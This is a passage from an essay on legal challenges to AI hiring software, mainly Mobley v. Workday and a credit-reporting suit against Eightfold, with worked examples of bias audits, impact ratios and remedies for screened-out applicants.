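This time, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed. Its July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* allowed Mobley's claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability but rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that the court also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday's software had rejected Mobley because of his race, age or disability, given the number and timing of the rejections and his allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. She did not find that it had done so, because at this stage a court must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

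Mobley's more than 100 rejections suggest that something may have been counting against him repeatedly, but they can't show what. If an applicant had an independent 5% chance of advancing each time, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%; with a 2% chance, it would be about 13%. The rejections could also have a lawful explanation, such as a résumé that the software can't read properly or a shortage of some skill. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence of automation, but a simple rule set by the employer, for example about availability for certain shifts, could also work that fast.

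The order's most important finding for other applicants is that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers delegate to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. Workday had argued that it only supplied software. Judge Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly builds a tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know, so if the vendor were exempt, apparently nobody would be liable. An explanation from the employer wouldn't help in such a case, because the employer couldn't disclose a rule it didn't know about.

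### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally let the age claims proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this a low bar. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this argument because the alleged injury, losing the chance to compete on equal terms, was the same for all of them. Applicants therefore did not have to show that they would have got the job.

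According to court filings cited by Sellers in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026), about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools. That figure counts applications, not people, and doesn't show that any of the rejections were unlawful. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks.

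Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reported. On 22 June she refused to dismiss the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday had argued that the state law could not cover people outside California who were applying for jobs outside the state. The judge found it sufficient that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs.

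The same ruling allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who joined the case later. She alleges that hiring software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. Her claim concerns asthma and having survived cancer, according to HR Dive. A faithful explanation would help this claim more than any other in the case. If an employer had told Hughes that a gap in her work history lowered her score, she would have had direct evidence of a proxy for illness.

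On 6 July a judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims. This is the latest decision listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By then the case was more than three years old, and no court had decided whether the software discriminates against anyone. Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

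### What Mobley must prove

To win on disparate impact, Mobley has to show the four things in the table. Workday could still defend the practice as necessary for the business.

| What Mobley must show | What he knew | What a true explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| A specific practice | He applied through Workday's platform, and some rejections came quickly or at night | Whether software or a person rejected him, and which tool |
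| Worse results for a group | Only his own results | Nothing |
| The practice caused the disparity | His résumé contained possible proxies | Which features counted against him, but not how they affected others |
| Workday acted for the employers | Workday's website said it could reject or advance candidates automatically | How far each employer relied on the software |

An explanation in 2017 might have saved him years of arguing about whether software was involved. If it had cited a missing skill, he might have learned that skill or dropped the matter. Even with an explanation, though, the second row of the table would still be empty.

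The plaintiffs have tried to fill this gap by asking Workday for its own bias tests and its customers' records of applicants. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants' records belong to the employers, and Workday has no right to demand them. Yet some of the employers, when asked for records, had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

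The judge did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with the government and documents on its compliance as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, so these could show whether it knew of disparities. But they cover only one employer, and a count of employees does not show who applied.

Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias. The plaintiffs argued that it could not advertise the tests and keep the results secret, but the judge held that mentioning them outside court did not waive the privilege. Applicants can therefore learn that Workday tests its products, but not the results. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises companies, recommend that employers have lawyers direct their bias tests for this reason. This is sensible advice for a company worried about lawsuits, but it also means that an employer that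 found an impact ratio of 0.60 would have a good chance of keeping it from the people it rejected.

### The suit against Eightfold

In a second case, the plaintiffs seek something much closer to an explanation. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another vendor of hiring software, in January 2026. They allege in their *Class Action Complaint* that Eightfold secretly collects information about applicants, much of it sensitive and often inaccurate, and scores them from 0 to 5 for employers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they also say that some of the data come from social media and that Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron.

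The applicants suing Eightfold rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that lets people see and correct the reports that others compile about them. If Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports" under this law, applicants should have received notice and a chance to dispute errors. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege they received neither. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their applications. By late April the case had moved from state to federal court. One of the main questions is whether the law covers such scores at all.

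Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* contrasts the Workday suit, which is about discriminatory outcomes, with the Eightfold suit, which is about process and transparency. The plaintiffs against Eightfold don't have to show that any group did worse, so they don't need the figures that Mobley lacks. But winning would give them a different kind of protection, which is access to their reports. If Eightfold recorded that an applicant left a job after three months when she had stayed for three years, she could have that fixed. If the report were accurate and her score were low because of a proxy, she would see the score and might suspect the cause, but she would have no error to correct.

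Equal treatment of groups wouldn't resolve the complaint against Eightfold either. Even if the company's product has the impact ratio of 0.957 that its researchers reported, it could still hold false information about thousands of individuals. Applicants need protection from both unequal treatment and false information, and neither lawsuit would fully provide both.

### What a remedy needs besides reasons

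For the 1,000 applicants, the employer first has to count how many people in each group applied and how many were selected, for each job and at the cut-off it actually used. Combined totals can hide differences between groups at individual employers. Suppose a vendor serves two employers, each with 100 applicants from each group. At one, the software selects 40 from group A and 20 from group B, and at the other, 20 and 40. The combined ratio is 1.0, but the ratio at each employer is 0.50. Sellers mentions similar research from Stanford University, which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit of its overall results and still screen people out unfairly.

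The employer can't tell from a ratio of 0.60 what caused it, so it also needs an audit by someone who doesn't profit from a good result. The auditor should be free to publish, since a privileged report can't help anyone outside the company. Suppose the auditor finds that the software penalises career breaks, which have no bearing on the job. When the auditor reruns all 1,000 applications without the penalty and with the same cut-off, the software selects everyone it selected before, plus 10 people from group A and 50 from group B. The totals are now 210 and 170, and the ratio rises to 0.81. The auditor would still have to investigate the remaining gap.

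The second run also identifies the 60 people who lost an interview because of the penalty, including the 10 from group A. This is an advantage of software, because nobody can rerun a recruiter's past judgement. But the employer can rerun the model only if it has kept the applications, the prompt and the exact version of the model. If the employer rents the model, the developer may have since withdrawn it.

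Someone who can offer interviews, not just add notes to the file, should then read those 60 applications afresh. If the jobs have gone, the employer owes each applicant compensation, but not a full salary. If one interview in ten led to a job, each applicant lost roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting one, so the payment could be about a tenth of what the job was worth to them. Applicants who were stronger or weaker than average might dispute that figure.

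The employer must also stop using the penalty and test the corrected software before relying on it, since repairing one bias can make another worse. If the vendor can't correct the software, the employer should withdraw it. Otherwise the next 1,000 applicants will have the same problem, however good their letters are. Mobley's complaint likewise asks for a declaration that Workday discriminated, an order to stop, changes to its products, lost pay and damages, and legal costs, but not for an explanation of why the employers rejected him.

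Few applicants could obtain any of this alone. Edwards and Veale would therefore give regulators, charities and other watchdogs the power to examine a whole system for accuracy and bias, instead of only challenging decisions on behalf of individuals. A regulator with access to the employer's records could find the ratio of 0.60 before anyone complained. It would need enough staff to look and the power to order a repair when it found a problem.
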